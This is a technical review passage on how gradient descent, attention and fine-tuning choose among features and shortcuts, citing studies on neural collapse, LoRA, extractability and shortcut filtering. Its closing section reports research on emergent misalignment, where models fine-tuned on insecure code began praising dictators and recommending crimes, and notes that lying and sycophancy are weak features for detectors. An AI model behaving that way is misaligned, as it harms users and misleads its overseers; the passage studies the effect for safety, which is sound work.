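If context vectors can vary freely and all tokens are equally common, the theory predicts neural collapse, in which contexts with different next tokens end up equally far apart, however similar their meanings. Yet language models represent similar contexts in similar ways. To study this discrepancy, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs combined an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. Each input's label was one of eight combinations of color and shape, such as "red circle", and nothing in the labels indicated that "red circle" and "red square" had anything in common.

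After 30 passes through the data, the models still grouped inputs by shared color and shape, but by 10,000 passes the largest model had moved toward separating them equally. The similarities that a pretrained model brings to fine-tuning may therefore depend on when pretraining stopped, as well as on the pretraining data.

### How attention selects tokens

Attention layers in transformers build context vectors by taking weighted averages of token vectors. Each token vector x gets the attention score xᵀWz, where W is a trainable matrix and z is a query vector, such as that of the last token. A softmax turns these scores into the weights.

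In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023), Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues study one attention layer with a fixed linear classifier on top. In each training sequence, the optimal token is the one that would give the lowest loss if the layer used it alone. Because the layer outputs an average, the loss approaches its lower bound only as the optimal token's share approaches 1, which again requires unbounded weights. The maximum margin solution here is the shortest W that puts the optimal token's attention score at least 1 above every other token's in the same sequence. For almost all datasets, such a W exists if the dimension of the token vectors is at least the number of sequences and also at least the number of tokens per sequence minus one.

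Unlike in the linear case, gradient descent may converge to the margin solution for the wrong tokens. Consider one sequence with label +1, a fixed query, and three tokens: A = (−3, 2), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 0). The classifier reads only the second coordinate, so A is optimal. Because the query is fixed, Wz acts as a single vector p, and each token's attention score is p·x. Starting from p = (0, 0), gradient descent selects A. Starting from p = (2, 0), it selects B and never switches to A. At that starting point, A receives only about 0.03% of the attention, so almost all of the gradient comes from the comparison between B and C, which favors B.

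Tarzanagh and colleagues show that this can happen whenever the selected tokens are better for the loss than the tokens exactly at the margin. Gradient descent is guaranteed to converge to the optimal tokens if its first step already separates them from the others and later steps keep them separated by some minimum margin. In simulations with random data, gradient descent found the optimal tokens more often as the number of dimensions grew, and nearly always in high enough dimensions.

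*Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves convergence from any starting direction under stricter conditions. The starting weights must be small. Token vectors must be nearly orthogonal, except that optimal tokens of the same class share a direction, and all non-optimal tokens in a sequence must be equally good for the loss. In the example, B and C are not equally good. If B were (1, 0), so that both contributed nothing, every starting point would lead to A. With normalized steps, the distance between the direction of W and its limit shrinks at least as fast as t^(−3/4), much faster than the 1/log t of ordinary gradient descent in linear models.

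*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a similar result for the squared loss. Gradient descent converges to a maximum margin direction at a logarithmic rate if the tokens are separable, the loss tends to zero, and training settles into a stable late phase. The paper does not claim that gradient descent always meets these conditions.

#### Attention in next-token prediction

*Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) finds a split like the one in Thrampoulidis's theorem. For all training sequences that end in the same token, the paper draws an arrow from the correct next token to every other token in the sequence. If a path of arrows leads from token A to token B but not back, A has priority, and attention learns to ignore B whenever both are present. If paths lead in both directions, the difference between the attention scores of A and B converges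 to a finite value. The weights that enforce priorities grow without bound in a maximum margin direction.

This result holds from any starting point, but it requires the correct next token to appear in the input, since the layer can only copy. It also requires a particular loss and a fixed output layer matched to the token vectors. With other losses or output layers, Li and colleagues again saw training converge to solutions that select the wrong tokens.

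#### Optimal tokens can be shortcuts

The optimal token is the best one for the training loss, which may not be the one the trainer intended. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) also considers training the classifier together with the attention weights. In that case, the optimal tokens are those that give the classifier the largest margin when attention selects them.

In the code example, suppose each text has one token that shows whether it is code, with scale a, and one that shows its language, with scale b, and that attention can tell these two kinds of token apart. Without counterexamples, selecting the code tokens gives a margin of a and selecting the language tokens gives a margin of b, so the language tokens are optimal whenever b is larger. One counterexample makes the code tokens optimal, because the language tokens no longer determine the label. Linear models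 without memorization features follow the same pattern, except that they combine the two features, while attention uses only one.

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, train the token vectors too. They show that the first gradient step moves each token's vector toward the classifier's direction in proportion to how much more often the token occurs in positive than in negative examples. If a Spanish word occurs six times in each code text and a programming keyword twice, and neither occurs in prose, the Spanish word's vector moves three times as far. Their theorem about the later selection of tokens assumes that each sequence contains exactly one token that predicts the label, so it does not cover competition between two predictive tokens.

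#### Separate key and query matrices

Transformers normally train W as the product of a key matrix and a query matrix, which changes the measure of length that training minimizes. If W is trained directly, that length is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that with separate matrices it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which favors low-rank solutions. The proof assumes that all non-optimal tokens in a sequence are equally good, that the starting matrices are suitably aligned with the data, and that the weights, scaled to a margin of 1, converge.

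### Fine-tuning keeps what the data do not test

In a linear model with squared loss, the solution that fine-tuning reaches can depend on the pretrained weights. Suppose the first input coordinate is the intended feature, the second is a shortcut, and the correct output is twice the first coordinate. Pretraining has left the weights at (0, 3), and the only fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0) with target 2. Every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 0), so the second weight stays at 3 and training ends at (2, 3). On the input (1, 1), the fine-tuned model outputs 5 instead of 2. From zero weights, the same training would have reached (2, 0), which gives the correct output.

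As in the first section, gradient descent reaches the fitting solution nearest its starting point, which in fine-tuning is the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning therefore adds the smallest change to those weights that corrects the pretrained model's errors on the new data. The weights stay the same in any direction orthogonal to all the fine-tuning inputs, so fine-tuning cannot remove an inherited shortcut in those directions.

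Keeping the shortcut feature constant in the fine-tuning data is not enough to remove the shortcut. Suppose the model also has an offset, initially zero, and the inputs are (1, 1) with target 2 and (−1, 1) with target −2. Training from weights (0, 3) ends at weights (2, 1.5) and an offset of −1.5. The offset cancels the shortcut on these inputs, but on (1, −1) the output is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, which has the wrong sign. Adding the input (1, −1) with target 2 would bring the shortcut's weight to zero.

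Fine-tuning does not correct a shortcut that already fits the fine-tuning data. For example, suppose a linear model starts with weight 0 on the intended feature and weight 2 on the shortcut. It predicts the target 2 exactly for the input (1, 1), so the error is zero and training changes neither weight.

*LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this argument, credited to Xue and colleagues, to explain why fine-tuned models can fail on new data even when the fine-tuning data contain no shortcut. The paper adds that fine-tuning can introduce a second shortcut without removing the one learned in pretraining. For example, if a model pretrained to attend to backgrounds is fine-tuned on pictures of mostly white ducks, it might then rely on both background and color.

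They fine-tuned a pretrained language model to recommend movies and products. Across 20 changes in the data, such as a later time period, the fine-tuned model did worse than both the pretrained model and one trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data. This fits the explanation but does not identify which shortcuts the model used. Their remedy combines the pretrained model with a small model trained from scratch, which cannot have inherited the pretrained model's shortcuts.

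### What logistic loss changes

With the logistic loss on separable data, the starting point does not affect the limiting direction, but it still affects individual predictions, sometimes permanently. Suppose the weights start at (0, 3), where the second is an inherited shortcut, and the only signed fine-tuning example is (1, 0). The first weight grows without bound while the second stays at 3, so the shortcut's relative influence shrinks to zero. On the input (1, −1), the output turns positive once the first weight exceeds 3, after about 20 steps of size 1. If the inherited weight is 10 instead, the output turns positive only after about 22,000 steps, when the training loss is below 0.00005, and fine-tuning usually stops long before then.

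On the input (0, 1), the output stays at 3 throughout training because the first weight has no effect there. The starting point can also decide the outcome when the limiting direction gives a tie. If the weights start at (0, 2) and the signed example is (1, 1), both weights grow equally. The limiting direction (1, 1) would give the input (1, −1) an output of zero, but the actual output stays at −2 throughout training.

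### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

These calculations carry over to a large network if fine-tuning changes its weights so little that the output is nearly linear in the change. The model's output is then approximately

f(x) + g(x)·Δ,

where f(x) is the pretrained output, g(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and Δ is the change in the weights. In effect, fine-tuning trains a linear model whose input is g(x) instead of x. This is the kernel view of fine-tuning, named after the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product g(x)·g(x′).

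With squared loss, one can then predict the result before training. For a single fine-tuning example x′ on which the pretrained model's output falls short of the target by e, the new output on x is f(x) + e × g(x)·g(x′) / |g(x′)|². In the linear example, g(x) is x itself, so the formula gives 3 + 2 × 1/1 = 5 on the input (1, 1), as before. With more examples, one solves a system of equations, as in ordinary linear regression. Fine-tuning leaves the pretrained model's output on x unchanged if g(x) is orthogonal to the gradients of all the fine-tuning examples. This condition depends on both the data and the pretrained weights.

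A model with two weights shows where the linear approximation breaks down. Let its output be u × v × x, with u = v = 1 after pretraining, and fine-tune it on the input 1. If the target is 1.1, the approximation increases each weight by 0.05, which gives an actual output of 1.1025. If the target is 4, it increases each weight by 1.5, which gives an actual output of 6.25. Training the model without the approximation would instead end at u = v = 2, where the kernel is four times its original value.

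The kernel view is thus most plausible when the pretrained model is already close to producing the right outputs and training is short. There are at least two cases in which it fails:

- With the logistic loss on separable data, the weights grow without bound if training continues, so a nonlinear model eventually leaves the region where the approximation is accurate. The approximation can describe the early path but generally not the limit.
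- If the trainer attaches a new output layer with zero weights, the gradients for all earlier layers are zero at first. The initial kernel then describes only the new layer and misses any later changes to the model's internal representation.

One can test the approximation by computing the kernel before and after fine-tuning, but only the first of these measurements is available in advance.

### What low-rank adapters can reach

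Many practitioners fine-tune only a small number of added weights. LoRA, the best-known method, leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, which are trained. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers. Training a rank-8 adapter changes only about 65,500, because A reduces the layer's input to 8 numbers and B maps these back to 4,096.

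A rank-8 adapter can change a layer's output in at most 8 independent directions, and the change can depend on at most 8 linear combinations of the inputs. A rank-1 adapter, for example, cannot change the output by (1, 0) on the input (1, 0) and also by (0, 1) on the input (0, 1). The limit matters only if the data require more independent changes than the rank allows. For a single linear layer with squared loss, the smallest change that fits n examples has rank at most n. Any change to a layer with one output has rank at most 1, so low rank alone does not prevent such a layer from memorizing examples or using a shortcut.

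Adapters can also lead gradient descent to a different solution even when they can represent the nearest one. In the usual setup, B starts at zero and A starts at random values, so the first step changes only B. At that point the kernel is computed from inputs projected by A, and two orthogonal inputs may no longer be orthogonal after projection.

In the earlier example, the weights start at (0, 3) and the input (1, 0) has target 2. If A starts at (0.6, 0.8), training a rank-1 adapter with very small steps moves the weights to about (2, 4.08) instead of (2, 3). The inherited shortcut gets stronger, even though its value was zero in all the fine-tuning data. If A starts at (0.6, −0.8), the shortcut's weight falls to about 1.92. Making the starting values of A ten times smaller reduces the shift from 1.08 to 0.11. An adapter can therefore change the weights in directions that the data do not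 span, and in this example the random starting values determine whether the shortcut gets stronger or weaker.

The results on key and query matrices suggest that training a product of two matrices may favor changes with a small nuclear norm. But those theorems concern attention weights trained without a frozen pretrained matrix, and their starting conditions differ from LoRA's, so they do not establish which solution LoRA selects.

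## Predicting which of two confounded features a fine-tuned model will use

Two features are confounded when they agree on all or nearly all of the training examples. It is then hard to predict from the labels which feature a fine-tuned model will use, but the pretrained model may be a better guide because it represents some features much more prominently than others. Researchers have tested this by measuring features in a pretrained model, fine-tuning it on confounded data, and checking its answers on inputs where the features conflict.

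### Extractability and the share of counterexamples

A fine-tuned model can use a worse feature even when a better one is available and the training data favors it. After BERT, an early pretrained language model, was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, it classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet 10% of the training pairs with such overlap were not labeled as implications, and simple classifiers could identify who did what to whom from BERT's internal representation with over 90% accuracy.

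In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on the share of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data and on how easily the model can extract the intended feature compared with the shortcut.

They measure extractability by the number of bits it takes to send a feature's values to someone who already has the sentences and the pretrained model. They divide the data into blocks of increasing size, and a classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts the feature's values in the next one. Each value takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct value. That is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99. The total over all blocks is the feature's minimum description length (MDL), which is low if the classifier becomes accurate after few examples.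 Relative extractability is the shortcut's MDL divided by the intended feature's, so it exceeds 1 when the intended feature is easier to extract.

A first test used a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the shortcut. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, 200 counterexamples among 200,000 sequences were enough for the network to make no errors. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers are equal, which had an MDL about a thousand times the shortcut's, the network kept misclassifying counterexamples even when they made up a large part of the training set.

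To test pretrained models, Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of 2,000 sentences each, labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one dataset, the intended feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples to the shortcut at which the fine-tuned model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the smaller this share was, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases, the ratio of the two features' minimum description lengths (MDLs) predicted the result better than either MDL alone. When the intended feature was clearly easier to extract, the models used it without seeing any counterexamples.

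Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that the relationship is causal. Using extractability as a check before training also has a practical drawback. They measured the intended feature's MDL by training classifiers to tell counterexamples from sentences with both features, which requires labeled counterexamples. A trainer who has these could add them to the fine-tuning data instead.

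They also suggest that fine-tuning may not help a model use a feature that pretraining has left too hard to extract. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, later reported something similar in small synthetic models, where fine-tuning mostly added small changes on top of existing capabilities.

#### The same test with reinforcement learning

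In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated the test with rewards in place of labels. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of film reviews, and rewarded positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and negative text otherwise. For four of the tasks, the table shows the share of counterexamples in the training data at which the model earned a high reward on new counterexamples.

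| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt starts with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Prompt starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| High score out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces near the start | Prompt starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |

The order is as predicted, but the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. In this setup, the correct response to a counterexample is negative text, so a model that always writes negative text does well on counterexamples. At a share of 50%, the model's reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest it may have learned to behave as if the intended feature were never present.

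On prompts that had only the intended feature, a combination absent from training, more counterexamples helped in the task with scores out of ten but not in most of the others. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, so their results cover only training that went reasonably well.

### One strength per feature

Extractability compares two features at a time. If each feature had a single strength that applied in every pairing, we could predict which feature a model would use in untested pairs. The 2026 study that gave the example of Spanish code and English prose tested this with 37 text features. They range from surface marks (such as capital letters or one inserted word) to style (such as formality or emotional tone) and content (such as whether a passage contains a false claim).

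Each pair of features gives four kinds of passage. The model trains on two in which the features agree perfectly, such as Spanish code against English prose, and is then tested on the other two, Spanish prose and English code. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 allowed all four kinds. Training on each of these pairs in both orientations (the other here is English code against Spanish prose) gave 1,326 contests.

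A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote most of the passages from a shared pool of topics, so that the topic would not give away the class. A second one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked that each passage had the right features. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, in two ways:

- **Fine-tuning** changed all the model's weights. The prompt gave the passage, stated that it belonged to category X or Y, and asked for the letter.
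- **Probing** left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations (its internal representation), averaged over the passage.

The outcome of a contest is the classifier's log-odds in favor of one feature over the other, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The study then looked for 37 numbers such that the outcome for features A and B is close to

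strength of A − strength of B.

Each feature's strength is calculated from its results against other features, as a chess player's rating is calculated from games. To test the fit, the author left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the missing result. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes. Differences in passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance.

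The rankings were similar in other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rank correlation with four larger models from three developers was at least 0.98 for probes and between 0.82 and 0.92 for fine-tuning. On an earlier set of 21 features, the model usually used the same feature whether it learned to name a category or to behave differently on the two kinds of passage, for instance by answering truthfully on one and falsely on the other. The pattern held only partly when six features were confounded at once.

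Language and leetspeak (writing 4 for a, 3 for e), which affect the whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect such behavior could therefore learn almost any accidental regularity in its training set instead. In one test of emotional tone against lying, a fine-tuned model grouped an unemotional passage about ocean tides with the other unemotional texts at odds of about 270 to 1, even though every sentence in the passage was false. In a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning gave all the safety-relevant features more strength, but only harmful advice gained much.

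### What one gradient step predicts

A linear model gives strengths of this kind after a single step of gradient descent. Suppose that feature A adds a vector α to the representation of a passage for one of its values and subtracts α for the other. Feature B does the same with a vector β, and all passages share a vector m. The training set has equally many passages of two kinds:

- m + α + β, with label +1
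- m − α − β, with label −1

If the weights start at zero, every example has the same coefficient in the gradient of the logistic loss. After one gradient step of size η on the average loss, the weights are therefore (η/2)(α + β). The shared vector m cancels because it occurs equally often with both labels.

On a conflicting passage m + α − β, the output is η/2 times

(α + β)·m + |α|² − |β|².

For the opposite passage, m − α + β, we reverse the sign of the output so that a positive number again means following A. This gives η/2 times

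−(α + β)·m + |α|² − |β|².

The average of the two is (η/2)(|α|² − |β|²), a difference between the strengths of the two features. Each feature's strength is proportional to its squared scale, as in the a² − b² rule for the code classifier. This holds even if the features are not at right angles, because the terms with α·β cancel.

For example, features with scales 1, 2 and 3 have strengths 1, 4 and 9, in units of η/2. The second is stronger than the first by 3, the third is stronger than the second by 5, and the third is stronger than the first by 8, the sum of the other two gaps.

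If training continued indefinitely, the same features would win, but the gaps would no longer add. Suppose the features are at right angles, m is zero, and the maximum margin classifier outputs ±1 on the training passages. The gap between features with scales a and b is then (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), which cannot exceed 1. For the same three features, the gaps are 0.6, 0.38 and 0.8, so the first two sum to more than the third. The study found that its largest gaps were somewhat smaller than the additive rule predicted, mainly for probes, and training beyond the first step could be one reason.

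#### Probes follow the prediction and fine-tuning departs from it

The study makes a similar argument for probes. With strong regularization, a probe's weights point roughly along the difference between the two class averages, which is also the direction of the first gradient step. To test this, the study measured how far each feature moves the average activation of a passage in the pretrained model. This distance described probe strengths well, even for odd features such as a planted random string.

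For fine-tuning, the same measurement had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with strength. Planted marks were much stronger than their effect on the average activation suggested. The author guesses that a fine-tuned model can use attention to find a cue that occurs in one place, whereas averaging dilutes it. If a planted word changed the activation at only one of 200 positions, the average would move by 1/200 of that change. Using activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, raised the correlation to 0.85. The study did not measure how far a feature moves the gradient g(x), which would be the relevant scale in the kernel view of fine-tuning.

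Reversing the correlation reveals a second departure. If training pairs A with the opposite value of B, the first step gives the weights (η/2)(α − β), and the average gap on the conflicting passages is again (η/2)(|α|² − |β|²). This holds even if the features interact, that is, if their joint effect on the representation differs from the sum of their separate effects. So the orientation of the correlation should make no difference.

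Reversing how the features were paired almost never changed which one a probe used, but it sometimes did for fine-tuned models. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Reversal also changed which feature the model learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with the use of parentheses. This happened more often when the two features were correlated in the model's activations, but many correlated pairs showed no such effect, and the author found no conclusive explanation. The calculation covers only one step from a neutral starting point. Apart from chance differences between passages, the cause must be something it leaves out, such as an initial bias toward one answer, later steps, or changes in the representation itself.

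When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same letter for nearly every passage. Repeating the training on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model used.

#### Changing the winner

The simplest way to make a fine-tuned model more likely to use a weak feature is to name that feature in the prompt. Replacing the neutral prompt with one that described the intended feature and told the model to ignore everything else moved the model toward that feature in a large majority of cases, including most of those in which it had favored the other feature. With Qwen3.6-27B, this worked even for lying. Models relied less on a few of the strongest features when the prompt named them.

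Naming a feature in the instruction hardly changed the probe results, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model represented it. Naming a feature thus changes the model's answers without much changing its representation of the passage. A prediction based only on the passages would miss this effect.

Exaggerating the weaker feature, such as by making every sentence a blatant lie, shifted fine-tuned models toward it by 3.7 nats on average. This shift reversed 58% of the close contests but not the lopsided ones, where the gap was 10 to 30 nats. The same exaggeration shifted probes by only 0.22 nats and changed the winner in one of 663 contests.

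Counterexamples also helped, and what mattered was their number rather than their share of the training data. The result of the earlier calculation with memorization features also depended on the number of counterexamples and not on the size of the majority. In the linear coin task, however, the share was decisive before the limit. Lovering and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether the number or the share mattered.

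The author also added a third kind of passage to the training set, such as English code labeled as code, and tested the models on the fourth. A linear model without memorization features would then ignore language in the limit. The fine-tuned models classified the fourth kind correctly in 69% of pairs. They consistently failed when the original gap exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved lying and other safety-relevant behaviors. When the competing feature was leetspeak, adding the third kind of passage barely helped.

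The author reports that an automated research system and a coding assistant did most of the work, and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct, and worries most about how the passages were generated. The strengths come from contests between the same features, so the 92.4% measures how well some fine-tuning runs predict others. Only the comparison with activations tests a prediction from the pretrained model, and fine-tuning fits less well there.

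### How much data it takes to leave a shortcut

Feature strengths predict the winner when the training data contain no counterexamples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how much data a model needs before it changes from one feature to another. They treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule's predictions are uncertain or wrong. For a rule that takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of D bits per label, the total for N examples is

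L + N × D.

A simple shortcut has a small L but a larger D, so it gives the shortest description when N is small. The robust rule, which uses the intended feature, takes over when its better predictions have paid for its greater complexity. Setting the two totals equal gives the point of change:

N_min = (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust).

A second change can follow if some still more complex rule predicts the training labels better than the robust one, for example by recognizing where each example came from. The learner then leaves the robust rule at

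N_max = (L_complex − L_robust) / (D_robust − D_complex).

Between the two thresholds, the learner uses the intended feature. More data helps below N_min and does harm above N_max.

#### A test with colored digits

Marty and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below 5 or not. Each image came from one of two sources. In one, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colors were reversed. Some versions also had a watermark, a column of black and white pixels that identified the source. To use it, a network had to learn up to 100 arbitrary patterns per source.

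In the first scenario, the digit always determined the label, and three quarters of the images came from one source. Color alone predicted the label 75% of the time, which left 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If the digit rule took 811 more bits to describe than the color rule, the learner would switch to the digit rule at 1,000 examples.

In the second scenario, the sources were equally common, so color alone did not help predict the label, but 15% of the labels were flipped. The digit rule left 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label, while watermark and color together predicted every label, including the flipped ones. If the combined rule took about 6,100 bits more to describe than the digit rule, the learner would switch to it at 10,000 examples.

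These description lengths are only illustrative. To estimate the real ones, Marty and colleagues trained networks on increasing numbers of examples in which only one feature carried information about the label. They defined a rule's length as the loss above the network's final loss, summed over new examples. This is close to the MDL of Lovering and colleagues, but it excludes errors that would remain after any amount of training.

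They varied the noise and the number of watermark patterns, and compared the predicted points of change with those of networks trained on all the features together. The correlation was 0.976. In the second scenario, reliance on the digit did peak at an intermediate amount of data and then decline, but the networks switched gradually rather than suddenly as the theory predicts.

The theory also suggests why the number of counterexamples could matter more than their share. Suppose the robust rule is always right but takes 811 more bits to describe than a shortcut that fails on a share ε of the examples. The table shows when the learner switches to the robust rule.

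| Share of counterexamples | Bits per label left by the shortcut | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 1,729 | 173 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 10,038 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 71,090 | 71 |

The share falls by a factor of 100, but the required number of counterexamples changes by only a factor of about 2.4. Without counterexamples, both rules leave zero bits, so N_min is infinite and the simpler rule is preferred at any dataset size.

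So far the evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch on one artificial task, with features that can be cleanly separated. Marty and colleagues expect pretraining to shorten the description of robust rules and so lower N_min, but they did not test this. Their estimates also take a lot of compute, since each point on a learning curve requires training another network. Like extractability, the estimates can be made only after someone has identified the competing features.

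### A shortcut that survived filtering

A trainer who cannot list the possible shortcuts might instead use the pretrained model to find them, by removing every training example that the model can already answer using only the wrong part of the input. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about short video clips. The answer options describe similar actions with the same objects, such as moving a cup left or right, so the text alone should not reveal the answer.

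The filter gave the model each question three times without the video, shuffling the options, and removed the question if the model was right every time. This reduced the training set from 63,526 questions to 56,922. On evaluation questions filtered the same way, the model scored 19.3% without the video. This is below the 25.7% expected by chance because the filter removes questions that the model happens to get right.

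Fine-tuning on the filtered data raised accuracy with the video from 49.1% to 89.6%. But it also raised accuracy without the video to 49.8%, nearly twice the chance level. This text-only shortcut was present after the first pass through the data and after training on as few as 1,000 questions. It also formed in all seven video models that Shin and colleagues tested.

Within the training distribution, the shortcut seems harmless because the model still gains a great deal from the video. The harm appeared on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and freely written questions, where the model gained less from the video after fine-tuning. Accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, while accuracy without it rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. On five other benchmarks, fine-tuning improved accuracy with the video on four and reduced it on one, while accuracy without the video rose on all five.

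The filter failed because it detects only regularities that the pretrained model already uses. Any other relation between the wording of the options and the correct answer stays in the data, and fine-tuning can teach the model to use it. Shin and colleagues did not identify which relation the model learned. It was not the position of the correct answer, since reshuffling the options in every pass left the shortcut almost unchanged.

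In the terms of Lovering and colleagues, the filter measured what the model could do before training instead of how quickly it could learn. A more direct check would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the text alone and test it on held-out questions. If the copy beat chance, the text would contain a usable shortcut, even if nobody could say what it was. The check would not show how much a model trained on both text and video would rely on that shortcut.

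Shin and colleagues restricted the training itself. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the inputs to each layer while the model processed 400 questions without their videos. In each layer, they found the directions that contained 95% of the strength of these text-only activations, on average about 250 of 3,584 dimensions. After every training step, they removed the part of the weight change that acted on those directions, so each fine-tuned layer responds to them exactly as it did before. Fine-tuning a linear model already preserves its response to directions absent from the fine-tuning inputs, and this restriction extends that effect to directions that the inputs contain.

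| Training | Accuracy with video | Accuracy without video | Perception Test, with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 19.3% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% | 61.1% |
| Fine-tuning with random directions removed | 89.6% | 49.6% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuning with text directions removed | 89.2% | 25.3% | 64.3% |

Removing equally many random directions left the shortcut in place, so the choice of directions matters. Removing the text directions only once, after ordinary fine-tuning, suppressed the shortcut but reduced accuracy with the video to 82.4%. The method also prevents the model from learning legitimate new uses of the text within those directions, and it does not cover any part of the shortcut outside them. The trainer does not need to describe the shortcut but must know which part of the input the model should not rely on alone. The code classifier's input had no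 such part that could be left out, because language and content are properties of the same words.

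## Predicting wider changes in behavior from the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on inputs unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and coauthors fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). On eight questions that the researchers had selected, 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning that they conflicted with human values, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen beforehand. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

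Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behavior in which both the prompts and the content of the responses fall outside the fine-tuning domain, and which is not merely the result of a loss of ability.

At least two kinds of model fit the training data, so the result depends on which one gradient descent selects. One writes insecure code and otherwise behaves normally, while the other has a generally malicious character. Both match every example because the training set contains only coding requests.

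A linear model shows how gradient descent can select the broad solution. The model's output is the strength of harmful behavior, which is initially zero. The first input coordinate is 1 on coding requests and 0 on all others. The second represents what all requests share and is always 2. If the only training example is a coding request, (1, 2), with target 1, the smallest weights that fit it are (0.2, 0.4). The output on any other request, (0, 2), is 0.8, so most of the harmful behavior carries over. The narrow solution, (1, 0), is a weight vector more than twice as long. Gradient descent would select it if the training set also included one ordinary conversation, (0, 2), with target 0.

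Real models show a similar preference. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and coauthors that training reaches the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one. Restricting the weight changes might strengthen the preference, since *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) reports the most misalignment with low-rank adapters of intermediate rank, though the results were noisy.

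The outcome also depends heavily on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. On average, models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In the linear example, the narrow and broad parts grow together from the first step, but misalignment could still appear late if the broad part has to pass some threshold before it changes what the model writes.

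### Projecting the data onto a trait

If a malicious character already corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, one could check before training whether the data point that way. Chen and coauthors proposed this in 2025, using directions they call persona vectors. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes how they find the direction for a trait such as dishonesty:

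1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes 40 questions, half of them for finding the direction and half for testing it.
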